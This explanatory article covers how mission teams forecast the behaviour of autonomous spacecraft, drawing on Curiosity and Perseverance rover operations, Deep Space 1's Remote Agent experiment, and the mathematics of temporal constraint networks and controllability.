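# How mission teams forecast what an autonomous spacecraft will decide

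## Why do operators need to know in advance what a spacecraft will do?

Spacecraft operators run a spacecraft from the ground after launch. They choose what it should do, send it commands, and read the data it returns to find out what happened. They can't do this in real time when the spacecraft is far from Earth, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach the outermost planets. A rover on Mars also returns most of its data through orbiters that pass overhead a few times a day. So the ground team sends instructions in batches, usually a day's worth or more, and the spacecraft carries them out on its own. The team bases each batch on an hour-by-hour forecast of the spacecraft's state until the next contact.

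On most missions the batch is a command sequence, a list of commands that the spacecraft carries out at times or in an order fixed on the ground. Since the late 1990s a few missions have flown software that makes some of the choices on board. NASA's Perseverance rover has worked this way since October 2023. Such software can use time and energy that a fixed list wastes, but it also makes the spacecraft's activities harder to forecast.

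An activity is a unit of work in a plan, such as a drive or a set of images. Each activity has a duration and needs resources, which include time, energy, data volume and shared equipment such as the camera mast, which cannot be used for a drive and a science observation at once. A planner decides which activities run and when, and an executive starts, delays and stops them while the plan runs. On Perseverance both are flight programs. They are separate because computing a schedule can take tens of seconds, while an activity should start within a couple of seconds of its scheduled time (Gaines, 2025, *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*). Both programs call command sequences to drive the wheels or fire a laser, rather than controlling the hardware directly, much as the older rovers' software does.

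### One planning cycle

The best-documented example of the older method is Curiosity, a car-sized rover that landed in Mars's Gale Crater in August 2012. *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations* (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016) describes its routine. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours 40 minutes. The team sends commands during an uplink window in the rover's morning. The rover then works through the day and sends data back during three to five relay passes. The most important is what the team calls the decisional pass, the last one whose data reach Earth before the next planning shift begins. If the next day's drive depends on a picture, the rover must take it before the decisional pass, and the picture must fit into that pass.

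When the data arrive, engineers assess the rover's health and check how the previous plan went. A second group, working about a week ahead, has already prepared a skeleton plan with the sol's main objective, its communication windows, and guidelines for how much energy, time and data volume the team may use. Scientists and engineers write their own pieces of the plan, and a science planner merges them. The whole team then meets to compare the predicted totals with the limits, and cuts activities if the plan exceeds them.

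After a second meeting to approve the plan, the team turns it into sequences. A master sequence controls the whole sol. It wakes the computer and shuts it down, starts each block of activities at its scheduled time, and stops any block that runs too long. The team then simulates the sequences, checks them against the mission's flight rules (partly with software, partly by hand), and holds a last meeting to approve transmission.

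All of this has to finish before the uplink window. Early in the mission it took 16 hours, split between two shifts; by 2015 the team had cut it to 9.5. Perseverance's planning shift averaged 6.5 hours as of November 2024 (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, 2024). Part of this time goes to negotiation. Ramaswamy, Kim and Davidoff (2021) describe hundreds of operators from different disciplines, with their own, often overlapping objectives, who must agree on one plan in a fixed period and often revise it several times. They have little room to respond to a late surprise. On one Curiosity shift, a last-minute correction meant the computer had to stay on longer than planned. The team agreed to leave less charge for the next plan than the guideline specified, rather than rework the energy budget.

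### What each forecast is for

Curiosity's generator turns the heat of decaying plutonium into electricity, about 110 watts at the start of the surface mission and less each year. An hour of driving or of observing with the mast instruments uses roughly 200 watt-hours. The battery covers the difference, so the team forecasts its state of charge (the energy left, as a percentage of capacity) through the whole plan. The team mostly watches the minimum charge and the charge at handover, when one plan ends and the next begins. The minimum must stay above 40 percent, because a deeper discharge could damage the battery. The charge at handover matters because an experiment that uses a lot of power later in the week may depend on it.

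Heating uses the same battery and takes time. The motors in the mast, arm and wheels, and the electronics of some cameras, must be warm before they can operate safely, and warming them takes longest in the early morning. The team therefore has to predict the temperature to decide when to start heating. By contrast, Curiosity's laser spectrometer, ChemCam, gives better data after cooling.

Operators forecast how much data each activity will produce and how much each relay pass will carry. During a 2015 drive campaign, the team cut back on pictures of the rover's new surroundings on six sols because it expected the decisional pass to carry too little data. On five of those sols, the passes up to that point carried more than predicted (267 megabits instead of 153 on one sol). On the other, they carried 44 megabits instead of 51. The caution looks excessive in hindsight, but a missing picture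 could have prevented much of the following sol's work.

The forecast also protects hardware. Before the arm reaches for a rock, engineers must establish that the rover is stable, because a slip with the arm extended could drive its instruments into the ground. They judge this from data taken at the rover's current position. One drive in the same year left Curiosity on footing too unstable for arm work, and the team needed another drive to move it.

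A rover's plan depends on the outcome of the previous one, because the team needs to know where the rover stands and what lies around it to aim an instrument or plan a drive. Because a sol is longer than an Earth day, the rover's afternoon data sometimes arrive too late for a team that works daytime hours. The team then writes a plan covering two sols and normally keeps the rover parked on the second, since a drive would make the pictures already sent to Earth useless for the next plan. Curiosity's operators call these restricted sols, while Perseverance's call them constrained sols. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) counts about 40 percent of the sols in that rover's second and third science campaigns as constrained.

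### What a fixed timeline cost Curiosity

A fixed timeline needs protection against activities that run long, so Curiosity's team left margin after a block of activities. Margin is time, energy or data volume set aside in case the forecast is wrong; here it is a gap in the timeline. The team also scheduled a cleanup period after the margin, when the master sequence stops anything still running and returns the instruments to a known state. The master sequence waits for this period even if everything has finished early.

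Gaines and colleagues set out to measure how much this and other features of operations limited what the rover got done. They studied three campaigns from 2014 and 2015, 67 sols in all: a survey of the Pahrump Hills outcrop, a long drive through a valley named Artist's Drive, and the study of a boundary between two rock formations at Marias Pass. For each sol they compared the activity plan with the rover's telemetry and read the team's daily reports to learn why it had added or removed activities. They also interviewed thirteen scientists, rover drivers and shift leads.

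According to the interviews, good forecasts were hard to make. The duration of an imaging activity depends on automatic focus and exposure, image compression, and how long the mast takes to turn, and the team could not model any of these exactly. Temperature was a bigger problem, because preparing a table of heating times took so much effort that the mission kept only a few, for instance one for summer and one for winter. Each table assumed the coldest part of the period it covered, so for most of the year the team planned for colder conditions than the rover faced.

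Errors in time and temperature carried over into the energy forecast, which also had errors of its own. Telemetry gave only the rover's total electrical load, so when a camera, a heater and the computer ran together, engineers could not easily tell how much each had drawn. They rounded their estimates up, because an underestimate might drain the battery too far. The error then grew through the plan until the predicted and actual charge were both full and so agreed again. It grew largest in plans of several sols in which the battery never fully charged.

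On sol 949 the plan predicted that the charge would fall to 44 percent, close to the limit, but it fell only to 63 percent. The gap between predicted and actual heating was even larger, as this comparison from the study shows.

| Campaign | Sols | Warm-up heating, predicted | Warm-up heating, actual | Estimated room for more activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pahrump Hills | 19 | 11 hours | 4 hours | 72 hours |
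| Artist's Drive | 24 | 30 hours | 9 hours | 62 hours |
| Marias Pass | 24 | 36 hours | 12 hours | 70 hours |

The last column adds up to 204 hours, or about three hours a sol. Gaines and colleagues calculated this from generator energy that the rover could not use or store, and from time when the computer was on but idle. They counted either 200 watt-hours of surplus energy or two idle hours as one hour of driving or observing. They then confirmed that each campaign had enough unused daylight for the extra work.

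Margin explains only part of the 204 hours. Some of the slack arose because the team had no time to write more commands, and some because the rover had just driven and nobody on Earth had yet seen where it was. Gaines and colleagues conclude that this dependence on people on the ground probably limited productivity more than anything else, especially on restricted sols. Energy rarely limited these three campaigns, although none took place in winter, when heating uses the most. The fixed timeline was responsible for the time the computer spent awake and idle beyond what the team had planned. At Pahrump Hills, where the study examines this most closely, the predicted durations were fairly accurate, and most of the extra idle time came from margin and cleanup that the rover did not need.

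Bad forecasts also led planners to cut activities before sending the plan to Mars. In the first sols of Artist's Drive, they dropped or shortened several observations because they expected to run out of time, though telemetry suggests there may have been enough. The shift leads thought bad power forecasts did the most harm of this kind. Gaines cites the later example of sol 1170, when planners cancelled emptying a rock sample from one instrument and shortened weather measurements because the predicted battery charge was too low.

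Over periods of months, though, Perseverance's planners have set aside too little time. For the rover's first three campaigns they held back 23, 35 and 35 sols as margin for faults and other surprises, and Sun and colleagues report that the campaigns lost 61, 52 and 47 sols to such causes. Planners have to allow both for activities that finish a quarter of an hour early and for drives that stop short and lose a whole sol, because both are ordinary events on Mars.

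### One sol, worked through

An example covering one sol shows the drawback of a fixed timeline. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows the one on Curiosity. The team plans three activities before a relay pass at 15:00 and allows five minutes of cleanup after each.

| Activity | Fixed start | Forecast duration | Margin and cleanup | Actual duration | Idle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
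| Science before the drive | 10:30 | 60 min | 20 min | 50 min | 30 min |
| Drive | 11:50 | 100 min | 30 min | 85 min | 45 min |
| Images after the drive | 14:00 | 40 min | 15 min | 35 min | 20 min |

The rover works for 170 minutes and is awake but idle for another 95. Overestimated durations account for 30 of the idle minutes, and unused margin and cleanup account for the other 65. By the study's rule of thumb, the idle time is equivalent to about 47 minutes of driving or observing. The master sequence has no commands to fill the gaps because the team didn't know there would be any when they wrote it.

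Now suppose the onboard software may start each activity as soon as the previous one ends, and skip cleanup when none is needed. The drive begins at 11:20 and the last set of images at 12:45. Everything is done by 13:20, which leaves the 95 spare minutes in one block. The rover could use them to drive further, make an extra observation, or sleep and let the battery charge.

Two people interviewed by Gaines and colleagues proposed something close to this. They pointed out that the rover has current information on how long activities and heating are taking and how much energy is left, while operators on the ground get that information hours later, when the idle time has already passed. Perseverance's planner is based on the same reasoning, but Moffi and colleagues explain that operators still send up a predicted duration, energy use and data volume for every activity, and that these predictions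 are still cautious.

With movable starts and a free block, the team can predict less about the sol as a whole. Under the fixed timeline, the last images start at 14:00 as long as the earlier activities stay within their margins. With movable starts, they begin at 12:45 on this sol, but they would have begun at 13:10 if the first two activities had taken exactly their forecast time, and at 13:50 if both had used all their margin. The light differs between those times, which can matter. Curiosity's team once had to repeat an observation because the target had been in shadow. The free block widens the range of outcomes further, because a rover that sleeps through it ends with a fuller battery than one that drives on, and in a different place. If the sol is the first of a two-sol plan, the team has to write commands for the second without knowing which of these happened.

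## What did operators ask for when the first onboard planner flew?

NASA first flew an onboard planner on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies. The planner was part of Remote Agent, a program that engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote. Remote Agent controlled several of the probe's systems for about 35 hours in May 1999. The engineers had designed the first version to work without operators, and then had to adapt it for operators who wanted to know what the spacecraft would be doing when their commands arrived.

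Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner received a few broad goals, such as taking navigation pictures for an hour each day and running the ion engine for up to twelve hours. It worked out which activities these goals required (for instance, the probe had to turn its camera toward an asteroid before photographing it) and scheduled them. The executive expanded each activity into commands. A diagnosis component compared those commands with sensor readings, inferred which devices were working, and suggested repairs.

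The plan gave activities a range of start and end times, so a repair could take some time without disrupting later activities. If an activity could not finish by its latest allowed time, the executive abandoned the whole plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby mode that it could hold indefinitely, and requested a new plan from the planner. Generating the new plan took 50 to 90 minutes on Deep Space 1's slow processor.

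### From full autonomy to shared control

*Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, explains how the design changed before launch. In 1995 the team tested a prototype in a simulation of the Cassini probe's arrival at Saturn, when the main engine has to fire on time and Earth is too far away to help. The prototype made its own plan, replanned after a wide variety of failures, and reached orbit within the available time. But it handled only one short episode, and the team had not yet considered what operators would send up, what the spacecraft would send back, or how anyone on Earth would monitor it.

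Once the team began writing flight software with ground operators, the operators asked for much more. They wanted to send ordinary timed sequences in some situations, use the onboard planner in others, and sometimes do both at once. They wanted to run the planner on the ground or on the spacecraft and to switch between the two during the mission. They also asked for rules on when the software should replan by itself and when it should wait for help. If something went wrong, they wanted to force the spacecraft into a stable, predictable state and study the problem from there. They also wanted to correct the software's picture of the spacecraft, for instance by telling it that a sensor was faulty, and to switch off automatic fault responses so that they could make repairs themselves.

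Most of these requests are about prediction. On a traditional mission, operators know where each command falls in the sequence and have planned for its effects. Pell and colleagues note that as the spacecraft initiates activities at a higher level, its low-level state at any moment becomes harder to predict from the ground. A goal such as "photograph these asteroids" doesn't specify when the probe turns, which devices are on, or how it responds if a switch sticks. Even if operators have the current plan sent down, they cannot tell the exact state at a given time because the executive still has too much freedom. Pell and colleagues call this "a fundamental cultural change" in how people operate spacecraft.

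The uncertainty matters because the ground team still sends its own commands. Suppose operators change the attitude control settings, and the probe turns more slowly as a result. If the change arrives while the executive is running a plan based on the old turning speed, a turn may exceed its time limit and the plan may fail. On a sequenced mission, the team would have scheduled the change before or after the turn.

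The same uncertainty made telemetry harder to interpret. A current or temperature reading means little to operators who don't know what the spacecraft was doing at the time. Pell and colleagues therefore proposed to downlink the plan, a record of its execution and the diagnosis component's logs along with the raw readings, at least until operators trusted the software. This would use a lot of the downlink capacity, but early in the mission the probe would still be close enough to Earth to send that much data.

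### Four ways to coordinate the ground with the spacecraft

Pell and colleagues list four ways to keep commands from the ground from interfering with activities that the software has started. The bluntest is to put the spacecraft into a known state first by ordering the executive to abandon its plan and enter standby. The spacecraft then loses whatever activity was under way, which may be an observation that it cannot repeat. Operators would have to accept the same loss to add an urgent goal to the current plan, because the planner otherwise reads new goals only when it prepares the next plan.

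Operators could instead tie a command to a situation, for example by having the executive run a file of commands 30 seconds after the next session of navigation pictures. This avoided an interruption, but a fault could prevent the situation from arising. The planner also had no information about the file's contents, so operators had to make sure it did not conflict with the rest of the plan. If the plan failed before the file ran, the software dropped the file once its latest start time had passed. Operators could avoid that by defining the change as a goal, which the planner would reschedule after a failure, but engineers then had to add the goal to the planner's model.

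The third way was to give the software information as advice. If operators suspected that the data recorder was failing, they could declare it unusable to save it for an important observation, then declare it usable again. Operators could send these messages at any time, but the planner used each one only when it next made a plan, so they had to force a new plan if they wanted a message to take effect at once.

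Lastly, operators could restrict themselves to details that the planner and executive did not depend on, but it is hard to know which details those are. Pell and colleagues recommended listing the updates that operators could safely send at any time and reviewing everything else more closely. They considered advice and harmless details less troublesome than the first two methods, but both give operators less control. Only the forced state gives operators a firm forecast, and it requires stopping the plan.

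### Adjustable levels of autonomy

In response, the team let operators choose how much to leave to the software for each activity. If operators supplied only broad goals, the planner decided how to achieve them. They could also fill in part of the plan themselves, such as the first checks after launch and the most important observations, and leave months of quiet cruising to the planner.

The design also divided the mission into planning periods, a few hours long near a target and a few days long during cruise. Operators could set conditions for the end of each period, such as the probe using no more than 10 kilograms of fuel. The ground team would then have a bound on the fuel level at that point without predicting each activity before it.

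For tighter control, the team could write the complete plan on the ground, either by hand or with a copy of the onboard planner, and check it before sending it. The executive still had some freedom over timing and repairs when it carried out the plan. A ground-made plan had to begin from standby, because that was the only starting state the team could count on when writing it. Operators could also chain several such plans, starting each in the state they predicted the previous one would end in. If a prediction was wrong, the chain broke and the probe waited in standby for instructions. Onboard plans ran without a stop between them, because the executive gave the planner the activities that would be under way at the changeover.

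Below this level, operators could bypass the planner and send timed commands, much as on any other mission. Pell and colleagues expected a team to begin there, move to plans made on the ground, and hand over more as it gained confidence. They did not aim for full autonomy in every phase. It would save a great deal of routine work on a ten-year cruise to Pluto, but the single day of the flyby might justify a hand-built sequence. The software could also reduce its own autonomy. If it found no plan, or if plans kept failing, it stopped planning and waited for help.

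All this made the software more complicated. The team could have removed most of the coordination problem by allowing parameter changes only in standby. But each change would then have interrupted the mission, and Pell and colleagues feared that operators would avoid the onboard planner in any phase when they might want to change something.

### Rehearsals before the flight

In 1997 the project changed the basis of its flight software and reduced Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the team intended to start with a plan made on the ground and move up to onboard planning. The first scenario would last 12 hours and include taking pictures of asteroids, but it would not use the ion engine or onboard planning. A six-day scenario would then use the whole system. In March 1999, the project ruled out switching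 off the camera and limited thrusting to about 12 hours, so the team replaced the six-day scenario with a two-day one.

To forecast the flight, the team ran an identical copy of the planner on a ground testbed with the probe's other flight software. The team also produced a file of predicted events, so that the right specialists could be at their consoles when those events were due. Later missions have built on this method. Running the planner this way was slow on the most realistic testbeds, which ran in real time and which the team had to share. The engineers completed ten tests in four weeks on one of them. They ran hundreds of other tests on simpler simulators that could skip idle time.

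The two-day scenario exposed gaps in these tests. With less slack between activities, the planner sometimes failed to find a plan in the time allowed. The team had assumed that turns would last at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. The test generator covered every pair of parameter values, but one failure depended on three parameters: the time to start the engine, the time until the next navigation session, and the length of the turn between them.

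A fault could force a new plan at any second of the two days, which Bernard and colleagues count as 172,800 possible start times. The team could not test them all, so it identified 25 times at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. It found two more bugs and concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team wrote procedures for such a failure.

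Bernard and colleagues maintain that operators can predict Remote Agent's behavior "within an envelope", as they do with automatic fault protection. Their lessons learned weaken this comparison, because they admit that no method yet existed for describing how the software would behave in new situations, which made it hard to say where the envelope ended. The 88 tests mapped the envelope for a single variable, the time of a replan, in one scenario.

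### May 1999

The operators never ran the 12-hour scenario, which used a plan made on the ground. An unrelated fault on 6 May put the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also needed time to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July, so only the week of 17 May remained for Remote Agent, and the project went straight to the two-day scenario. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues call this decision strong evidence of the project's confidence, though the lack of time seems at least as good an explanation. Starting with a plan they already knew would have let the operators rule out the onboard planner as the cause if the spacecraft had departed from that plan.

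The team got its first surprise within hours, from a graph that plotted how deep the planner was in its search against the number of options it had tried. A straight diagonal meant steady progress, and a flat or jagged line meant that the planner was undoing earlier choices. On 17 May the graph showed much more backtracking than the one the team had recorded on the testbed the day before, supposedly under identical conditions. The onboard planner still produced a correct plan. The engineers later found that the file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft differed from the file on the testbed, so the same software was solving a slightly different problem.

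Nayak and colleagues present this as a success because the planner coped with a late change to its goals. This is fair evidence of robustness, but it is less reassuring for forecasting. Operators who allocate power or staff by the rehearsed plan need that plan, and another valid one may not meet their needs. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that the discrepancy made them uncomfortable, much as autonomy made its critics uncomfortable. They answer that the planner's method for handling each picture had been tested, even if this combination had not. Their argument supports confidence that a plan will be sound, but operators still cannot know in advance which plan they will get.

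The second surprise was more serious. At around 7:00 a.m. on 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. Telemetry indicated that the program was still running but the plan had stopped advancing. The engineers used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives met. By late afternoon they had found the cause, a deadlock in which two processes within the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other.

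The failure in flight depended on chance timing. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe an error of the same form, which they had found in another part of the executive in 1997. A process checked whether anything had changed, found that nothing had, and went to sleep until the next signal. If the signal arrived between the check and the sleep, the process missed it. The remedy is to make the two steps uninterruptible, but the programmers had not done this in the code that failed in flight.

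JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the software's developers, as saying that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the bug. That many clean runs can still miss a rare bug. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs on average, there is about a 5 percent chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the flight, and Havelund and colleagues note that the tests had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

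Havelund and colleagues had found the 1997 error with a model checker, a program that works through every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Building that version took about twelve person-weeks, after which each search took 20 seconds or less. They found five errors in all, but they had modeled only part of the executive, and the code that failed in flight was outside that part. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, writes that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain. He says exhaustive checking is still uncommon on space missions because it requires rare expertise and copes poorly with continuous time and resources. Operators most need to forecast those quantities. A model checker might have established that the executive could not lock up, but it could not have predicted how much power the spacecraft would use on a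 given day.

The engineers still had to demonstrate the remaining 30 percent of the objectives. In about ten hours overnight, they designed a six-hour scenario with engine thrusting, three simulated failures and two consecutive plans, and tested it on the ground. They also wrote a fix for the bug. The project approved the scenario but rejected the fix because nobody had tested it enough. Pandu Nayak, the deputy manager of Remote Agent's development at Ames, told JPL that without onboard planning the ground team would have needed days to prepare a new plan. The planner made rehearsal more necessary and also faster, since the team could change the goals and run the same software again. But the project flew with a known bug, partly because it had appeared so rarely in ground tests, even though those tests had not led the team to expect it on Tuesday. The shorter run left fewer chances for the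 bug to recur, and the team prepared a procedure in case it did.

The deadlock did not recur on Friday, 21 May, but Remote Agent stopped partway through starting the ion engine. A message confirming a change in the engine's state never reached Remote Agent from the probe's main flight software. Nayak and colleagues consider the stop correct, given what the program had received. Its record of the engine's state was now wrong, but this did no harm and the program completed its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues say that the team knew lost messages could cause such errors and had decided that resending messages periodically was beyond the scope of the experiment. A perfect copy of the software on Earth, supplied with the engine's true state, would have wrongly forecast that the startup would continue.

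## How can a plan leave times open and still be sure to work?

A fixed sequence wastes time whenever an activity ends early, but making a new plan on board can be slow. Remote Agent's executive could instead start an activity earlier or later, within the range the planner had set, without making a new schedule. Perseverance's executive also uses this method, called flexible execution.

Leaving times open is risky because each start time the executive chooses limits its later choices. A late start that seems harmless in the morning can make it impossible to finish before the afternoon relay pass. Before the plan begins, the planner therefore has to prove that the executive cannot get stuck this way. The proof uses simple graph theory, which also shows the ground team how much the timing of each activity can shift.

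### A plan as a network of times

Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, set out the mathematics that Remote Agent's engineers later used. The variables in a simple temporal network are time points, such as the start of a drive or the end of a heating period. Each constraint limits the difference between two of them:

l ≤ Y − X ≤ u

Here Y must come at least l and at most u minutes after X. For a drive that takes between 85 and 125 minutes, X is the start, Y is the end, l is 85 and u is 125. A deadline has the same form, with X as a reference point such as the beginning of the sol.

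Suppose a rover wakes at time A, switches on a camera at time B and takes a picture at time C. It must switch the camera on within 10 minutes of waking. The camera needs 2 minutes to get ready and turns itself off 5 minutes after being switched on, so C must be 2 to 5 minutes after B. The rover must also take the picture within 10 minutes of waking.

To work out what these rules imply together, Dechter and colleagues draw a distance graph, with an arrow for each limit. The arrow from X to Y has length u because Y comes at most u minutes after X. The arrow from Y back to X has length −l because X comes at least l minutes before Y.

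| Rule | Forward arrow | Backward arrow |
|---|---|---|
| B comes 0 to 10 minutes after A | A to B, length 10 | B to A, length 0 |
| C comes 2 to 5 minutes after B | B to C, length 5 | C to B, length −2 |
| C comes at most 10 minutes after A | A to C, length 10 | none |

Adding the lengths along any path gives another limit. The path from A to C and back to B has length 10 − 2 = 8, so the rover must switch the camera on within 8 minutes of waking, although the first rule allows 10. In general, the shortest path from X to Y gives the tightest upper limit on Y − X that the rules imply.

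Some sets of rules contradict each other. If the picture had to come within 1 minute of waking, the path from A to C to B and back to A would have length 1 − 2 + 0 = −1, and A would have to happen a minute before itself. Dechter and colleagues call a network consistent if at least one set of times satisfies every constraint, which is true exactly when the graph has no negative cycle (a path, like this one, that returns to its start with a total length below zero). Without a negative cycle, every shortest path has a definite length, and the planner can find a solution by placing each event at its shortest distance from A.

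That solution puts every event at its latest possible time, with B at minute 8 and C at minute 10. The shortest distances back to A, with their signs reversed, give the earliest times, minutes 0 and 2. So the camera can come on between minutes 0 and 8, and the picture can follow between minutes 2 and 10. These windows depend on each other, because if the rover switched the camera on at minute 0 and waited until minute 10 to take the picture, the camera would already be off. A complete forecast therefore needs the allowed range of time between every pair of events. Dechter and colleagues call this table of ranges the minimal network, and a standard shortest-path algorithm computes it in a number of steps proportional to n³ for n events. An executive that follows the table can set the events' times one by one, in any order, without ever having to undo a choice.

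The method requires each constraint to allow a single unbroken range. But if a rover needs its mast for both a drive and an observation, either the drive must end before the observation starts or the observation must end before the drive starts. Dechter and colleagues show that with such either-or rules even the consistency check is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With 20 either-or rules, trying every combination of choices means checking more than a million combinations. The forecast may also have gaps between possible times. In Dechter and colleagues' example of two commuters with a choice of transport, one arrives either between 7:40 and 8:00 or at exactly 8:10.

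Remote Agent's planner made such choices itself and gave the executive a plan with only single time ranges. Ground controllers could therefore tell from the plan the order of a turn and the photograph that depended on it, even though neither time was fixed.

### Running the plan without recomputing it

The executive could recalculate every window each time an event occurs, but the calculation takes time, which makes the start of the next activity less precise. In *Reformulating Temporal Plans For Efficient Execution*, Muscettola, Morris and Tsamardinos (1998) wanted a faster executive for Deep Space 1 that would update only the windows of events that shared a constraint with the one that had just occurred.

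This executive can fail on the camera plan. The rover wakes at minute 0, and the executive reads the two rules that mention waking, which require the camera to be on by minute 10 and the picture to be taken by minute 10. It switches the camera on at minute 9, which neither rule forbids, but the camera won't be ready until minute 11, a minute after the deadline for the picture. The camera actually has to be on by minute 8, a limit that follows only from combining the rules. If the planner replaces the 10 in the first rule with 8 before the plan starts, the executive cannot make this mistake. Whenever it switches the camera on within that limit, it can take the picture two minutes later and still meet the deadline.

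Muscettola and colleagues call a network dispatchable if their simple executive always runs it correctly. An event becomes eligible once every event that must precede it has happened. The executive picks any eligible event whose window includes the current time, records when it happened, updates the windows of the event's immediate neighbors, and waits for the next window to open. It can keep waiting after that window opens, which leaves some room for delays that nobody modeled.

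Correct windows are not enough to make a plan dispatchable, as another of their examples shows. One task lasts 1 minute and another lasts 2. They must end together, and both must start within the 10 minutes after a reference time. The longer task therefore has to start exactly 1 minute before the shorter one. The full calculation gives windows of minutes 0 to 9 for starting the longer task and minutes 1 to 10 for starting the shorter one. Suppose neither has started by minute 5, when both windows are open. If the executive starts the shorter task then, the plan fails, because the longer one should have started at minute 4. Recalculating every window after each start would reveal the error only after it had happened. The fix is again to write down the implied rule that the shorter task starts exactly 1 minute after the longer one.

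Muscettola and colleagues prove that every consistent network has a dispatchable equivalent. The planner first adds every implied limit as an explicit constraint, so that an update to the immediate neighbors does the work of a full recalculation. It then deletes the constraints that never affect the outcome. In the camera plan, the rules imply that the picture comes at least 2 minutes after waking, but the executive can ignore this limit, since it already has to wait 2 minutes after switching the camera on. The savings were large on three plans for Deep Space 1:

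| Plan | Events | Arrows in the planner's version | Arrows with every implied limit | Arrows after deletion | Most arrows at one event, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 390 | 3,080 | 156 | 18, 11 |
| 2 | 39 | 144 | 1,482 | 102 | 14, 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 424 | 4,290 | 192 | 26, 12 |

The last column matters most for the executive because it limits the work any one event can cause. The plans were from the original six-day experiment. *Fast Transformation of Temporal Plans for Efficient Execution* (Tsamardinos, Muscettola and Morris, 1998) presents a faster conversion that also needs much less memory.

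The conversion leaves the set of permitted schedules unchanged, so a forecast from the original plan still holds, but it may make the plan harder to read. An operator who asked for a 10-minute limit and finds 8 minutes in the flight version has to trace the other rules to learn why.

### When the spacecraft cannot choose the duration

The executive decides when a drive starts, but when it ends depends largely on the terrain. Everything so far has assumed that the executive picks the time of every event. In *Contingent durations in temporal CSPs*, Vidal and Fargier (1997) pointed out that the older model ignored durations that "the external world" supplies. A consistent network guarantees only that some combination of durations works, and the actual durations may be different. They replaced consistency with controllability: whether the executive can meet the constraints for every duration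 within stated bounds.

Suppose an imaging session starts at minute 0 and lasts between 10 and 20 minutes, and a drive must start within 5 minutes after the session ends. The plan is consistent, because a 20-minute session and a drive at minute 20 satisfy both rules. But no fixed start time for the drive is safe, because it would have to be minute 20 or later in case the session lasts 20 minutes, and minute 15 or earlier in case the session lasts only 10. An executive that waits for the session to end and then starts the drive always succeeds.

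A plan is strongly controllable if one set of start times, chosen in advance, works for every possible duration. A fixed command sequence needs this property, and Curiosity's planners used margin to get it. Margin does not help with the imaging session, because scheduling the drive later makes it miss the 5-minute limit whenever the session ends early.

A plan is dynamically controllable if the executive can always succeed by reacting to what has happened so far, without knowing the future. The imaging plan meets this condition. Weak controllability requires only that a suitable schedule exists for each combination of durations, so the executive may need to know the durations in advance. Suppose a heater must come on between 5 and 8 minutes before the session ends. For a 10-minute session the heater must be on by minute 5, and for a 20-minute session it must stay off until minute 12. An executive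 that knew the session's length could choose correctly, but without that knowledge it cannot tell at minute 5 which session it is in. The plan is weakly controllable but may fail in flight unless the team relaxes the heater's limits or finds a way to predict the session's length.

*Recent algorithmic advances in simple temporal networks with uncertainty* (Hunsberger and Posenato, 2025) gives a fuller example, in which a repair technician's shift starts at 9:00. The drive to the client takes 20 to 40 minutes and the job takes 30 to 90. The technician must start within 10 minutes of arriving, work only between 10:00 and noon, and finish within 135 minutes of leaving the warehouse. To be sure of meeting these rules, the technician must leave between 9:30 and 9:50. If the technician left earlier, a quick drive would end more than 10 minutes before work may begin, and if the technician left later,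 a slow drive and a long job would run past noon. Any departure in that window works if the technician starts the job on arrival, or at 10:00 if that is later.

An executive that handles uncertain durations needs one more type of instruction, a conditional wait. For example, suppose one activity lasts between 1 and 10 minutes, and a second may start no more than 4 minutes before the first ends. The executive holds the second activity until the first has ended or 6 minutes have passed since the first began, whichever comes first. After 6 minutes, the first activity can last at most 4 more, so the second can safely start.

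These rules assume that the executive notices when an activity ends. Remote Agent missed such an event on its last day, when the message about the engine's state never arrived. Researchers have since found an efficient test for plans in which the executive can observe only some of the uncertain events. Someone must specify in advance which ones it can observe, so the guarantee still doesn't cover the unexpected loss of a normally reliable message.

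### How fast planners can check the guarantee

A planner may test many partial plans before it finds a good one, so a slow test limits how much planning it can do. When Vidal and Fargier introduced controllability, researchers suspected that dynamic controllability was too hard to check in general. Morris, Muscettola and Vidal (2001) proved otherwise: "Unexpectedly, the problem turns out to be tractable." They also showed how to run a plan efficiently once it has passed the test. Remote Agent had flown two years earlier. The 1998 conversion to dispatchable form protected its plans from bad choices by the executive, but did not guarantee that they would work for every duration the spacecraft might encounter.

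The test has become much faster since then. According to *A Faster Algorithm for Checking the Dynamic Controllability of Simple Temporal Networks*, the best earlier algorithm, by Morris, took time proportional to n⁴, where n is the number of events. The best bound is now mn + k²n + kn log n, where m is the number of constraints and k the number of uncertain durations. Deep Space 1's largest plan had 66 events and 424 constraints. If a plan that size had 20 uncertain durations, the bound would fall from 19 million steps to about 62,000, ignoring constant factors. In *Speeding up the RUL¯ Dynamic-Controllability-Checking Algorithm for Simple Temporal Networks with Uncertainty*, Hunsberger and Posenato made the method about ten times faster in practice, and they do not expect anyone to improve the worst-case bound.

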